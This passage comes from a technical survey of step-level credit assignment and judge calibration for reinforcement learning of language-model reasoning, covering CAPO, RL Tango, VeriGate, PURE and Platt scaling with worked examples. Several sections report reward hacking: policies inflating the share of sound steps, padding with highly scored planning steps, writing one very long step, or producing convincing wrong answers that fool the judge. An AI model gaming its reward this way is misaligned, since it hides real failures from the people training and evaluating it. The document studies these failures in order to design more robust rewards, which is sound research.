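$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y.$$

A rejected solution can't score above 0.4, and an accepted one can't score below 0.6. The rewards in the marble example are 1, 0.32, 0.24 and 0.90. Liu and colleagues use a similar mix of the average step score and the correctness label as a comparison method. They argue for using PRMs only to find the first error.

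PAPO compares reasoning only among solutions with right answers. It normalizes the outcome reward over the whole group, normalizes the process reward over only the right solutions, and adds the two. A and D each get +1 for a right answer. If the process reward is the share of sound steps, A gets another +1 for its reasoning and D gets −1, so the totals are +2 for A and 0 for D. B and C stay at −1 however good their opening steps were, so partial credit can't reinforce a wrong solution. The drawback is that when a group has exactly two right solutions and their process scores differ, they always get +1 and −1 for reasoning, even if the scores are 0.99 and 0.98.

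All of these schemes treat every step of a solution the same way, so D's correct fraction 16/64 is penalized as much as the false cancellation that follows it.

### A separate advantage for each step

CAPO gives every token its own reward, which is 2 or 0 for the final answer, less 1 if the token is in a wrong step. Xie and colleagues then normalize over all the tokens of all the solutions in the group:

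$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_{i,t}-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

The marble tokens have a mean reward of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 1.15. Judging by the verdicts, CAPO and the outcome reward push the same eight steps in the wrong direction. But CAPO pushes the sound steps in B and C down by 0.58 instead of 1, and the cancellation in D up by 0.29 instead of 1.

Whether CAPO rewards or penalizes the cancellation depends on how well the rest of the group did. If a share $p$ of the tokens is in solutions with right answers and a share $e$ is in wrong steps, the mean reward is $2p - e$. A wrong step in a right solution earns 1, so it gets a negative advantage only when $2p - e$ is above 1. In the marble group, $p$ is 0.44 and $e$ is 0.22, so the mean is 0.66 and the cancellation gets a positive advantage. If the group instead held D and three copies of A, the cancellation would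 get −3.87 and every sound step +0.26, whereas the outcome reward would give no update. This fits the view of Xie and colleagues that step penalties matter most late in training. A single sound step wrongly flagged in an otherwise clean group would also get a very large penalty.

The scheme also works when every response in a group is wrong. In a group of two copies of B and two of C, sound steps get advantages of +0.65 and wrong steps get −1.53, so the policy still learns from the sound steps in wrong responses.

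The selective scheme in *ScalePRM* starts from the advantage $A_i$ of the judge's overall verdict and deletes it wherever it disagrees with the verdict on the step:

$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A_i & \text{if } A_i \ge 0 \text{ and the step is correct}\\ A_i & \text{if } A_i < 0 \text{ and the step is wrong}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the verdicts are accurate, training pushes no step in the wrong direction. It reinforces seven steps in A and D, discourages the three wrong steps in B and C, and doesn't update the other eight. The cancellation in D is among those eight, so training stops reinforcing it but doesn't discourage it. If the judge rejected D as a whole because of that step, the overall advantages would be +1.73 for A and −0.58 for the others, and the cancellation would get −0.58. Whether the scheme can penalize this kind of error therefore depends on how the judge's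 instructions define the overall verdict.

Like plain GRPO, the selective scheme gives no update when the judge reaches the same overall verdict on every solution.

### Summing the rewards that follow

Neither CAPO nor the selective scheme uses the verdicts on later steps when computing a step's advantage. But a sound step can make later errors more likely. If the indirect opening that B and C share does this, the policy should learn to avoid it.

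When rewards arrive along the way, the standard policy-gradient rule is to multiply each token's gradient by the total reward from its own step onward, called the return:

$$G_j = \sum_{k=j}^{n} r_k$$

A token's advantage excludes rewards from earlier steps because the token can't change them. Mishra and colleagues warn that giving every step the solution's total reward, as one version of GRPO does, mixes past rewards with future ones and biases the advantage by an amount that grows with the number of steps. This bias doesn't change the expected update, because rewards already settled when the policy writes a token act like a baseline, but it makes the updates noisier.

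The 2024 paper that introduced GRPO included a step-level version that follows this rule. It normalizes the step rewards over all steps in the group and then sums them:

$$A_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{n_i}\frac{r_{i,k}-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

In that paper's experiments on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version did better than the outcome version. In the marble group, a sound step is worth +0.53 and a wrong one −1.87. The false division late in B also lowers the advantages of the steps before it. Step 3 gets −0.80 and step 2 gets −0.27, while step 1 has enough sound steps after it to stay positive. Step 5 gets +0.53 because it comes after the error. The cancellation in D gets −1.34 even though D's answer is right, because the formula contains no outcome reward.

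### RL Tango

*RL Tango* (2025) keeps this structure but makes two changes. It sets the reward of each step to $+1/K$ or $-1/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps in the solution, and it blends the summed result with the outcome advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = (1-\alpha)\,A^{\text{outcome}}_{i} + \alpha\,A^{\text{step}}_{i,t}$$

With GRPO, $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001, so the step verdicts guide early exploration and have little influence later, when the policy might exploit them. At 0.1, the cancellation in D gets +0.76 and the false division in B gets −1.04, close to the +1 and −1 of the outcome reward. No step in the marble group would change sign unless $\alpha$ exceeded 0.42. But in a group where every answer is wrong, the outcome advantage is zero, so the whole update comes from the verdicts.

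The judge learns alongside the policy. It earns a reward when its final verdict matches the answer key and when it follows the format, but not for its verdicts on individual steps. After 200 policy updates, a 7B policy averaged 46.1 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0 for GRPO with the answer key alone. Two other algorithms gained about as much. The policy reached GRPO's final accuracy on MATH500 after 60 updates.

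These are large gains for such a small weight, and the main experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from the advantage formula. A smaller test suggests that training the judge matters a lot. On a task of giving the last letter of each word in a list, a policy with a frozen judge made no progress for the first 20 updates and ended below plain GRPO, because the judge's step verdicts were inaccurate.

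### Four schemes with the same judge

*ScalePRM* compares four schemes more directly, using one fixed judge, the 14B model that explains its verdicts. The global step-reward scheme uses RL Tango's formula with a constant $\alpha$ of 0.2 and replaces the answer key with the judge's overall verdict.

| Scheme | Average on MATH500, AIME24 and AIME25 |
|---|---|
| Selective | 44.0 |
| Global step-reward | 41.2 |
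| Overall verdict only | 41.1 |
| Verdict plus share of sound steps | lowest of the four |

For comparison, GRPO with the answer key scored about 38. Adding the summed step rewards did not change the score, which suggests that RL Tango's gain comes more from training the judge than from the formula, though the two studies also differ in other ways, including the decay of $\alpha$. Using the share of sound steps made results worse because the policy learned to inflate it, as a later section describes.

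The selective scheme's lead of almost three points is the best evidence here for using step verdicts at all, but it is not strong, since a single AIME problem moves the average by 1.1 points. The scheme also needs a penalty on the number of steps to stop the policy from exploiting it.

### The order of summing and normalizing

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, reverse the order. They first add up the PRM's scores from each step onward and then normalize these sums over all the steps in the group:

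$$A_{i,j} = \frac{G_{i,j}-\operatorname{mean}(G)}{\operatorname{std}(G)}$$

*World Potential Model* (2026) standardizes step-level returns for agents in the same way. VeriGate applies the formula only in all-wrong groups. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it uses plain GRPO, so it would give the marble group the same advantages as the outcome reward does. The table shows the advantages the formula would give without this restriction.

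When sound steps count as 1 and wrong ones as 0, it matters whether the builder sums the rewards before or after normalizing them. If the builder sums first, early steps get high advantages regardless of quality because they have more steps after them to add up, and last steps get low ones. The correct last step of A gets −1.03, the same as the false division in B. In the all-wrong group of two Bs and two Cs, the advantages are +2, +1, 0, −1, −1 for B and +1, 0, 0, −1, −1 for C. C's addition error in step 2 therefore gets no penalty, whereas it would get −1.75 if the builder normalized first.

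Agrawal and colleagues prove that their advantages don't change if every sum $G_{i,j}$ for a problem is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive factor. They present this as protection against a policy that learns to raise all of the PRM's scores. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover an error that adds a constant to every *step* score, because that adds more to the sums of early steps than to those of late ones. Coding the verdicts as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 is such a change. In the marble group, it moves C's first step from +0.92 to −0.30. Normalizing the step scores before summing them removes the constant, because at that point it is still the same for every step.

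VeriGate nevertheless did better with summing than without it in the experiments. The next table shows the average of the six benchmark scores listed for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

| Training reward | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO with the answer key | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO with the answer key | 26.6 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |
| VeriGate without summing | 25.3 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7 |
| Product of the step scores as one reward | 10.0 |
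| Product of the step scores, with the gate | 26.7 |

The gate has by far the largest effect. With it in place, summed step credit beats a single reward per solution by only 1.1 points. Average accuracy is 3.0 points higher than with GRPO, and the paper's reported improvement of about 20 per cent is an average of relative gains. Two thirds of the 3.0 points come from AMC, where the policy solved 27.7 per cent of the problems, compared with 15.1 per cent under GRPO. For the 7B policy, the gain is 1.6 points.

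### Taking the minimum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that summing step rewards is the main reason policies learn to exploit PRMs. Best-of-N selection often scores a solution by its worst step, and the paper proposes training on the same quantity. In its method, PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's reward as its return, and later steps get zero.

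To avoid rewriting the training code, they transform the step rewards and then sum them as usual:

$$r_k^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_k/T}}{\sum_m e^{-r_m/T}}\; r_k$$

The fraction gives more weight to lower rewards. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full reward and the other rewards fall to zero, so the ordinary sum of the weighted rewards approaches the minimum original reward. Cheng and colleagues use a temperature of 0.1.

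In one of their training examples, a wrong solution began with three steps of general planning, which the PRM scored highly, and continued with six steps of actual work, some of them wrong. Before baseline subtraction, the summed form gave the planning steps +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 and every later step a negative value. A policy can increase that return by planning without solving the problem. The minimum form gave all nine steps values between −0.05 and −0.32, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

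The minimum also keeps the return within the range of a single step's reward, whereas a sum can grow with every step the policy adds.

In the marble table, where sound steps count as +1 and wrong ones as −1, the false division in B lowers the returns of all four steps up to and including it by the same amount. When steps tie, the transformation splits the reward evenly among them, A's +1 over four good steps and C's −1 over two bad ones, so the returns shrink toward the end. Plain verdicts also suit this scheme poorly because B has one error and C has two, but both have a minimum of −1, so fixing one of C's mistakes would not improve the return at C's first step. PRM scores or verdict probabilities give finer distinctions.

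Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the summed form collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30, below the 39.5 it scored before this training. Training with the minimum form remained stable over 200 steps.

| Policy | Answer key | PRM, minimum form | PRM and answers for a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
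| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

Training with the PRM alone roughly matched training with the answer key, and runs that used the PRM needed about 30 per cent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH500. The best-known result, an average of 53.3, depends heavily on one small benchmark, AMC23. The policy solved 33 of its 40 problems, compared with 24 for the policy trained with the answer key. Without AMC23, the averages are 46.0 and 45.3. The gain on Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing because it is spread over four of the five benchmarks.

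Summing step rewards doesn't always cause collapse. RL Tango summed them and trained without trouble, but it also scaled them by the number of steps, centered them and gave the outcome at least 90 per cent of the weight. In the runs where Cheng and colleagues summed rewards, the PRM supplied all or most of the signal.

### How the number of steps enters

Dividing the same text into steps differently can change a solution's advantages. The next table shows the average advantage over solution A's tokens when A is divided into one, four or eight equal steps, all of them sound. The other three solutions are as before.

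| Scheme | One step | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalize, then sum | 0.60 | 1.34 | 2.12 |
| The same with rewards of ±1/K | 2.88 | 1.67 | 0.59 |
| CAPO | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

With plain verdicts, each additional sound step adds to the total reward, which favors many small steps. Dividing each verdict by the number of steps, $K$, is meant to remove this bias by fixing the total reward of a flawless solution at 1. But normalization then subtracts the group's mean once per step. When that mean is positive, solutions with more steps lose more, so the bias now favors a few long steps.

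Cheng and colleagues found the same problem in a version of PURE that subtracted the average reward per step. Their policy ended up writing a single, extremely long step. They solved this by averaging the returns over tokens instead, and by dividing by the maximum length rather than the actual length. CAPO is unaffected because its rewards and its mean both depend on tokens. But CAPO depends on where the boundaries of a wrong step lie, since a longer step spreads the penalty over more text.

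### Comparing steps from different solutions

GRPO's baseline works because all the solutions in a group answer the same problem, but their steps start from different positions. The last step of A turns 1/4 into a percentage, for example, while the first step of C adds two numbers, and a return that is good for one may be poor for the other. *ScalePRM* lists this as an unsolved difficulty for algorithms without a learned baseline.

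Some steps in the marble group are comparable because they follow the same earlier steps. A and D have the same first two steps but differ at step 3, where A divides by 16 and D crosses out the sixes. If the return is the number of sound steps from step 3 onward, A's is 2 and D's is 1, so normalizing over just these two gives +1 to A's division and −1 to D's cancellation. B and C first differ at step 2, and the same comparison gives +1 to B's correct sum and −1 to C's wrong one.

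*EG-GRPO* (2026) applies this idea to agents that search for evidence. An action taken before the agent has found anything isn't comparable with one taken after it has established several facts, so the method first compares steps taken from identical states of knowledge. Such matches are rare because agents find evidence in different orders. When there are too few matches, the method uses broader groups, and finally all steps for the same question. It also caps the resulting advantages.

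Plain GRPO makes some of these comparisons without being designed to. If a right and a wrong solution share their first step, that step gets +1 from one and −1 from the other, and the two cancel, while the steps after the split keep their full advantages. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that shared openings are common enough in practice to give GRPO a rich set of implicit step rewards. The paper also finds that a step that occurs in many solutions gets counted many times, which can hinder both exploration and exploitation. It corrects for this by adding a normalizing factor to the loss.

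Older methods train a separate network to predict the baseline, and this network can give each step its own baseline. Cheng and colleagues tried such a network with PURE. Training was slightly steadier toward the end than with group baselines, but it converged a little more slowly, and the forward and backward passes took about 30 per cent longer. They chose a baseline computed from the other solutions in the group.

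## Calibrating the reward and checking it during training

A judge's probabilities can be consistently too high or too low. A builder with some labeled steps can fit a simple function that maps these probabilities to more accurate ones, without retraining the judge. The correction changes the size of the rewards but not their order, so its effect on training depends on how the builder computes the advantages.

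### A correction with two parameters

The usual function is Platt scaling, which stretches and shifts the log-odds of the judge's probability $p$:

$$r=\sigma\big(a\cdot\operatorname{logit}(p)+b\big),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A value of $a$ below 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a negative $b$ lowers all of them. The builder chooses the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most likely. With labels $y_i$ of 1 for a sound step and 0 for a wrong one, this means minimizing

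$$-\sum_i \big[y_i\ln r_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-r_i)\big].$$

Of the 20 steps used to illustrate the calibration measures at the start, the judge scored ten at 0.9, and seven of those were sound. It scored the other ten at 0.3, and three of those were sound. Because there are only two distinct scores, the two parameters can match both frequencies exactly. The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.20 and must become 0.85, the log-odds of the observed frequency, 0.7. The log-odds of 0.3 are −0.85 and must stay the same. This gives $a$ = 0.56 and $b$ = −0.38.

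The correction lowers the expected calibration error from 0.10 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.23 to 0.21. The AUROC stays at 0.70 because the order of the scores hasn't changed. The same function applies to scores that weren't among the 20. A probability of 0.6 becomes 0.46, and the 0.1 for the false division in solution B becomes 0.17.

### Collecting the labels and testing the fit

About a hundred labeled judgments are usually enough to fit two parameters. Agnihotri and Kapoor gave several judges the same number of labels, and their own judge improved little beyond 100. A hundred labels still leave some noise. If 50 of the steps score near 0.9 and 70 per cent of these are sound, the observed frequency has a standard error of 0.065. Steps from one solution also tend to be right or wrong together, so a hundred steps from ten solutions contain less information than a hundred from different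 problems.

The labels have to use the same definition of a correct step as the reward does, and the judge has to work exactly as it will in training. A correction fitted to scores from single critiques will be wrong for scores averaged over eight critiques, because averaging makes the scores less extreme.

Platt scaling partly corrects the extreme probabilities that written critiques produce. Suppose a judge's critiques nearly always end with a probability of 0.98 or 0.02, and the verdict is right 80 per cent of the time in both cases. The fit gives $a$ = 0.36 and $b$ = 0, which turns 0.98 into 0.8 and 0.02 into 0.2. The reward now reflects how often such verdicts are right, but it can't show which verdicts are wrong.

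More flexible corrections, such as isotonic regression, are riskier with so few labels. Isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing step function to the data. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of noisy language-model judges, found that this method overfits when the scores take only a few distinct values. The share of "correct" verdicts among eight critiques can take only nine values. The study recommends Platt scaling as the default when labels are scarce. Shares of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the builder should first move them slightly inward, for instance by adding half a vote to both the "correct" and "incorrect" counts.

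The builder then tests the correction on problems not used to fit it, keeping all solutions to one problem on the same side of the split. A low calibration error alone doesn't show that the judge can tell good work from bad. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) corrected judges' scores against workers' ratings of AI output and reduced the average bias to 0.003 or less, but a constant fitted to the same ratings, without a judge, did about as well. The builder should therefore also check the Brier score, which depends on both calibration and how well the judge separates good from bad.

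After the test, the builder freezes $a$ and $b$ for the training run. Otherwise, the builder couldn't tell from the log whether a change in the average reward came from the policy or from the correction.

### How far PRMs overstate success

Off-the-shelf PRMs can be badly overconfident if one reads their scores as the chance of reaching the right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2025) had six models write solutions and scored every prefix with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They compared each score with the share of eight sampled continuations that ended in the right answer. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (*Distributional Process Reward Models*, 2026) used the same PRM and the same six models. The table gives the range of calibration errors across the models.

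| Study | Problems | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | MATH500 | 0.10–0.28 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Park and colleagues | AIME 2024–25 | 0.24–0.51 | 0.00–0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | MATH500 | 0.17–0.44 | 0.03–0.24 |
| Ma and colleagues | AIME 2024–25 | 0.56–0.77 | 0.09–0.42 |

The two studies report different errors for the same uncorrected PRM, so only comparisons within a study are safe. In both, the errors were much larger on the harder problems, and nearly all of the error there was overestimation. In Park and colleagues' results for the distilled 7B Qwen model on AIME, scores that were too high accounted for 97 per cent of the Brier score.

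Some of this gap arises because its developers trained this PRM to recognize correct steps, and a correct step doesn't always lead to a correct answer. The smallest of the six models solved only 0.4 per cent of the AIME problems, so a score of 0.9 for its correct first step could be reasonable as a judgment of the step but far too high as an estimate of the model's chance of solving the problem. Park and colleagues also point out that the PRM has no information about which model will continue the solution.

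Neither study used Platt scaling. Park and colleagues tried three simple corrections, including temperature scaling, which has the $a$ of Platt scaling but not the $b$. These worked when nearly all scores were too high, but often failed on AIME. They instead fine-tuned a small part of the PRM to predict several quantiles of the chance of success, so that the correction could depend on the problem and the position of the step. Ma and colleagues learned a whole distribution from the PRM's internal state. Their MATH500 errors include the problems they trained on, which makes the method look better than it is. On AIME, where every problem was new, the error stayed at 0.30 or above for five of the six models.

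Both studies use the corrected scores at inference to decide how many solutions to sample, not as rewards. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a 99 per cent chance of at least one success takes $\ln 0.01/\ln(1-p)$ attempts. This is 2 attempts if $p$ is 0.9 and 44 if it is 0.1, so sampling stops far too early when the PRM is overconfident. Park and colleagues note that picking the best of a fixed number of solutions needs no calibration, because only the order of the scores matters.

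### Five rewards and one recipe

Agnihotri and Kapoor, whose first-error grading came up earlier, studied calibrated rewards in training. In their main experiment, the same judge, a Qwen model with an added output layer, gives only the probability that the final answer is correct. They adjust this probability with a Platt correction, which they fitted to 1,024 labeled MATH solutions written by four models other than the policy and then froze.

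Every run trained Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, and the runs differed only in the reward. They used the same 5,584 MATH training problems in the same order, with 32 problems per update, eight solutions per problem and 100 updates. Advantages were computed as in Dr. GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | Tokens per MATH500 solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
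| None (untrained policy) | 72.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 837 |
| Random 0 or 1 | 72.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 863 |
| Verdict-token probability | 75.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 856 |
| Calibrated readout | 76.8 | 16.5 | 10.8 | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 14.4 | 13.1 | 1,049 |

The random reward is a control, because Qwen models sometimes improve under reinforcement learning even when the reward carries no information. Here it added only 0.65 points on MATH500, which is within the noise. The calibrated readout beat it by 4.0 points, so the policy did learn from the judge's reward. The readout also matched the answer key to within 0.1 points without using any reference answers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the readout's score minus the answer key's was −1.75 to +1.50.

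It is unclear which of the two judges trains the better policy. The readout run scored 1.3 points higher (p = 0.16), but each reward had only one training run, and the verdict-token run was ahead halfway through training, 74.8 to 73.9.

The experiment also can't show that calibration helps, because the verdict-token judge had a Platt correction too. That judge used the same underlying Qwen model, prompt and labels, but produced the probability differently. A test of calibration would train one policy with a judge's raw probabilities and another with the same judge's corrected ones, and the five conditions don't include such a pair.

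Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, which built the readout model. The model writes no critique, so it is an alternative to critique-based rewards. The verdict-token judge wrote no critique either, and the researchers haven't yet trained a policy with a judge that does. The readout's main attraction is that it needs less computation. Scoring a batch of 256 solutions took 146 seconds of a 340-second training step, and the researchers estimate that sampling 8 to 32 critiques per solution would require generating ten to a hundred times as much text.

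### Calibration on the policy's own solutions

Each run also checked every sampled solution against the answer key without using the result in the reward. This gives 25,600 labeled judgments per run, all on-policy.

| Measured on-policy | Verdict-token probability | Calibrated readout |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.141 | 0.074 |
| Brier score | 0.106 | 0.077 |
| AUROC | 0.943 | 0.956 |
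| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.09 to −0.13 | −0.04 to −0.06 |
| Only right answer in a group of eight ranked first | 52.3% | 59.3% |

The readout's calibration error was half that of the verdict-token judge, and the gap between its average reward and the true accuracy stayed nearly constant over the 100 updates. Both judges gave rewards that were somewhat too low, whereas a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's errors would have pushed the reward above the accuracy.

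The judges differed much less in ranking than in calibration, and ranking determines which solutions a group update favors. In 57 per cent of groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so there was no right answer to rank above a wrong one. This may be why the better-calibrated judge didn't produce a clearly better policy.

### Where the correction failed

On the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy mostly failed, the same frozen correction made the readout overconfident. In the run that used the judge without the answer key, the readout gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17 per cent were. The calibration error rose to 0.11 and the AUROC fell to 0.89.

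Agnihotri and Kapoor explain this by the mix of problems. Of the solutions they used to fit the correction, 36 per cent were right. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an answer is right are the sum of two terms, one for the evidence in the answer and one for the share of right answers in general. Platt scaling absorbs the second term into $b$. If that share falls from 36 to 17 per cent and nothing else changes, $b$ should fall by

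$$\operatorname{logit}(0.36)-\operatorname{logit}(0.17)=-0.58+1.59=1.01,$$

which turns a reward of 0.5 into 0.27. The same reasoning fits the harshness in the main runs. On more than two thirds of those problems, the untrained policy solved at least half of its attempts, so its answers were right more often than the ones behind the correction.

Adjusting $b$ only partly fixes the problem, because the lower AUROC means the judge was also worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The researchers propose refitting both parameters on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems, but haven't tried it.

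Right answers in this run earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, instead of 1 and 0. These averages must include the run's partial credit for sound steps. If they didn't, then with 17 per cent of answers right they would imply an average probability of 0.46, not 0.28. The partial credit is therefore part of the reason the gap between the two averages is smaller than 1.

The next table shows the effect of the narrower gap in a group with one right answer and seven wrong ones. In the last row, the wrong answers' rewards still average 0.41 but vary: 0.21, 0.31, 0.41 three times, 0.51 and 0.61.

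| Rewards | Mean subtracted | Also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Right 1, wrong 0 | +0.875 and −0.125 | +2.65 and −0.38 |
| Right 0.73, wrong 0.41 | +0.28 and −0.04 | +2.65 and −0.38 |
| Right 0.73, wrong 0.21 to 0.61 | +0.28 and −0.24 to +0.16 | +1.82 and −1.56 to +1.04 |

Without the division, as in this experiment, the narrower gap makes the update about a third as large as it would be with rewards from the answer key. With the division, the size of the gap doesn't affect the update as long as all wrong answers get the same reward. When their rewards differ, the wrong answer at 0.61 gets a positive advantage in both columns, more than half as large as the right answer's. Neither the division nor a higher learning rate can change that proportion.

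If the eighth answer were also wrong and got 0.41, the advantages would range from −0.20 to +0.20 without the division and from −1.79 to +1.79 with it.

### Evidence against dividing small differences

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dropping the division by the standard deviation of the rewards improved results with a learned, continuous reward but made little difference on mathematics with a 0/1 answer check. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, with the division, the minimum noise in a problem's gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so halving the variance doubles this minimum. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) subtracts only the mean for this reason, since its reward is a continuous Brier score.

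Even a small bonus can badly harm training. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave an agent a reward of 10 for completing a household task in ALFWorld and a small bonus for predicting what it would observe next. A program checked the predictions, so no judge was involved. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus was the main difference between attempts, and the division enlarged it to advantages of about 7 to 9. Making the bonus ten times smaller changed almost nothing, and at all three sizes tested the agent ended up completing at most 1 per cent of its tasks. Removing only the division restored its success to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

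Step credit from a judge is a more useful signal than predictions of the next observation, and SGPO improved its policies while still dividing by the group's standard deviation. But under GRPO, a small weight doesn't make a doubtful step reward safe. When every answer in a group is wrong, only the step rewards differ, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

### Calibrating step verdicts

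Agnihotri and Kapoor also measured calibration on the 16,548 labeled steps of *ProcessBench*, by asking whether each step was correct given the solution so far. The fit used several hundred step labels from 100 solutions.

| Judge | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict token, uncorrected | 0.940 | 0.122 | 0.211 |
| Verdict token, corrected | 0.940 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
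| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, corrected | 0.954 | 0.051 | 0.012 |
| Readout, uncorrected | 0.972 | 0.051 | 0.073 |
| Readout, corrected | 0.972 | 0.041 | 0.011 |

The correction helped the verdict-token judge most, halving its Brier score. After correction, all three judges had nearly the same calibration error, and the remaining differences in Brier score followed differences in AUROC. Correcting the readout hardly affected how well it found the first error, with an average F1 of 0.770 before and 0.772 after. These solutions came from other models, and the researchers didn't use these step probabilities in training, so the result doesn't show that step rewards stay calibrated as a policy changes.

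### Carrying a correction to other subjects

A correction fitted on one subject may not suit another. The next table shows the calibration error before and after applying the MATH correction to answers in four other areas, again judged as a whole.

| Subject | Readout, before | Readout, after | Verdict token, before | Verdict token, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (used for the fit) | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
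| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The correction improved the readout in every area but made the verdict-token judge worse in all four new ones. The readout's correction was mostly a downward shift ($a$ = 1.04, $b$ = −0.56), while the judge's combined a shift with a strong compression ($a$ = 0.72, $b$ = −0.80). That compression may have been specific to mathematics, which would explain why it didn't transfer. Anyone using verdict tokens should therefore expect to fit a new correction for each subject.

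The readout performed worst on code. Of the 487 programs it gave a raw probability above 0.9, only 74 per cent were right, compared with 87 per cent of MATH answers above the same threshold. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a judge that reads a program without running it can miss the unusual input that makes a hidden test fail. Refitting with 100 labeled programs lowered the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. The refitted probabilities reflect the judge's uncertainty more accurately, but running the tests would remove much of that uncertainty.

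### What to log during training

The policy changes with every update, so a correction that passed its test can go out of date. Where an answer key exists, the builder can log whether answers match it, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did, even if the reward doesn't use that result. Steps have no answer key, so somebody has to label a fresh sample of them at intervals. The builder can use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between reward and label, to estimate how many labels are needed. With a score of 0.21 and 100 labels, the average difference has a standard error of at most √(0.21/100), or about 0.05. That is precise enough to detect that the judge has become too generous by 0.15, but not by 0.03.

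Errors can also cancel out in the average difference. If right answers get 0.2 too little and an equal number of wrong answers get 0.2 too much, the average difference is zero, but the gap between right and wrong answers has shrunk by 0.4. It is better to log the average reward of right and wrong answers separately, along with how often a right answer outranks a wrong one in the same group.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends checks that need few or no labels, such as tracking the distribution of scores, the share of rejected solutions and the disagreement between judges. It also advises keeping a versioned record of prompts, thresholds and normalization, since a change to any of them changes the reward.

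Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, adjust the calibration automatically. They keep a fixed set of labeled answers from the untrained policy. At each update, a classifier learns to tell the current policy's answers from the old ones, using features of the judge's assessment, and labeled answers that resemble the current ones get more weight. The weighted errors then give each new answer $i$ a range of plausible rewards with midpoint $c_i$ and half-width $h_i$. Pairs of answers with wide ranges count for less in the advantage:

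$$A_i=\frac1G\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\lambda}{h_i+h_j+\lambda}\,(c_i-c_j)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weight falls with width. If every range shrinks to a point, the formula becomes the Dr. GRPO formula. The method's average accuracy was 5.2 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the best competing method trained on both labeled and unlabeled problems, and 7.0 per cent higher on tasks unlike the training data. These gains reflect the whole method, not just the reweighting. The reweighting also assumes that answers with the same assessment are as likely to be right as before. A policy that learns to write convincing wrong answers breaks that assumption, so fresh labels are still needed.

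### When the order of the scores is enough

Calibration has little effect when a single reward scores the group and the builder divides by the standard deviation. It has no effect if there are only two distinct scores, but with more it can change the sign of the advantage for a solution scored near the mean. For scores of 0.99, 0.85 and 0.6, the middle solution is 0.04 above the mean. The Platt correction from the 20-step example changes the scores to 0.90, 0.64 and 0.46, which puts the middle solution 0.02 below the mean. The advantages of the best and worst solutions keep their signs, so better ranking usually helps more here than better calibration.

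Without the division, calibration affects the size of the update. The same correction turns scores of 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.7 and 0.3, which makes the update a third smaller. If the judge is equally overconfident on every problem, a different learning rate can offset this. If its overconfidence varies by kind of problem, some kinds get too much weight and others too little.

Calibration also matters whenever the builder does more with the judge's scores than compare them with each other, for example by adding step credit to a 0/1 outcome reward or penalizing every step with a probability below 0.5.

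Step rewards need more careful calibration because many formulas compare steps from different points in a solution. Suppose a judge gives opening steps 0.95 if they are sound and 0.80 if they are wrong, and gives final steps 0.75 and 0.60. At each position, sound steps score higher than wrong ones. But if all four kinds are equally common, the mean is 0.775, so the wrong opening steps get a positive advantage and the sound final steps get a negative one. A single Platt correction can't fix this because it keeps 0.80 above 0.75. The builder would have to fit a separate correction for each part of the solution, or compare steps only with others at a similar point.

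## When verdicts are wrong or the policy exploits them

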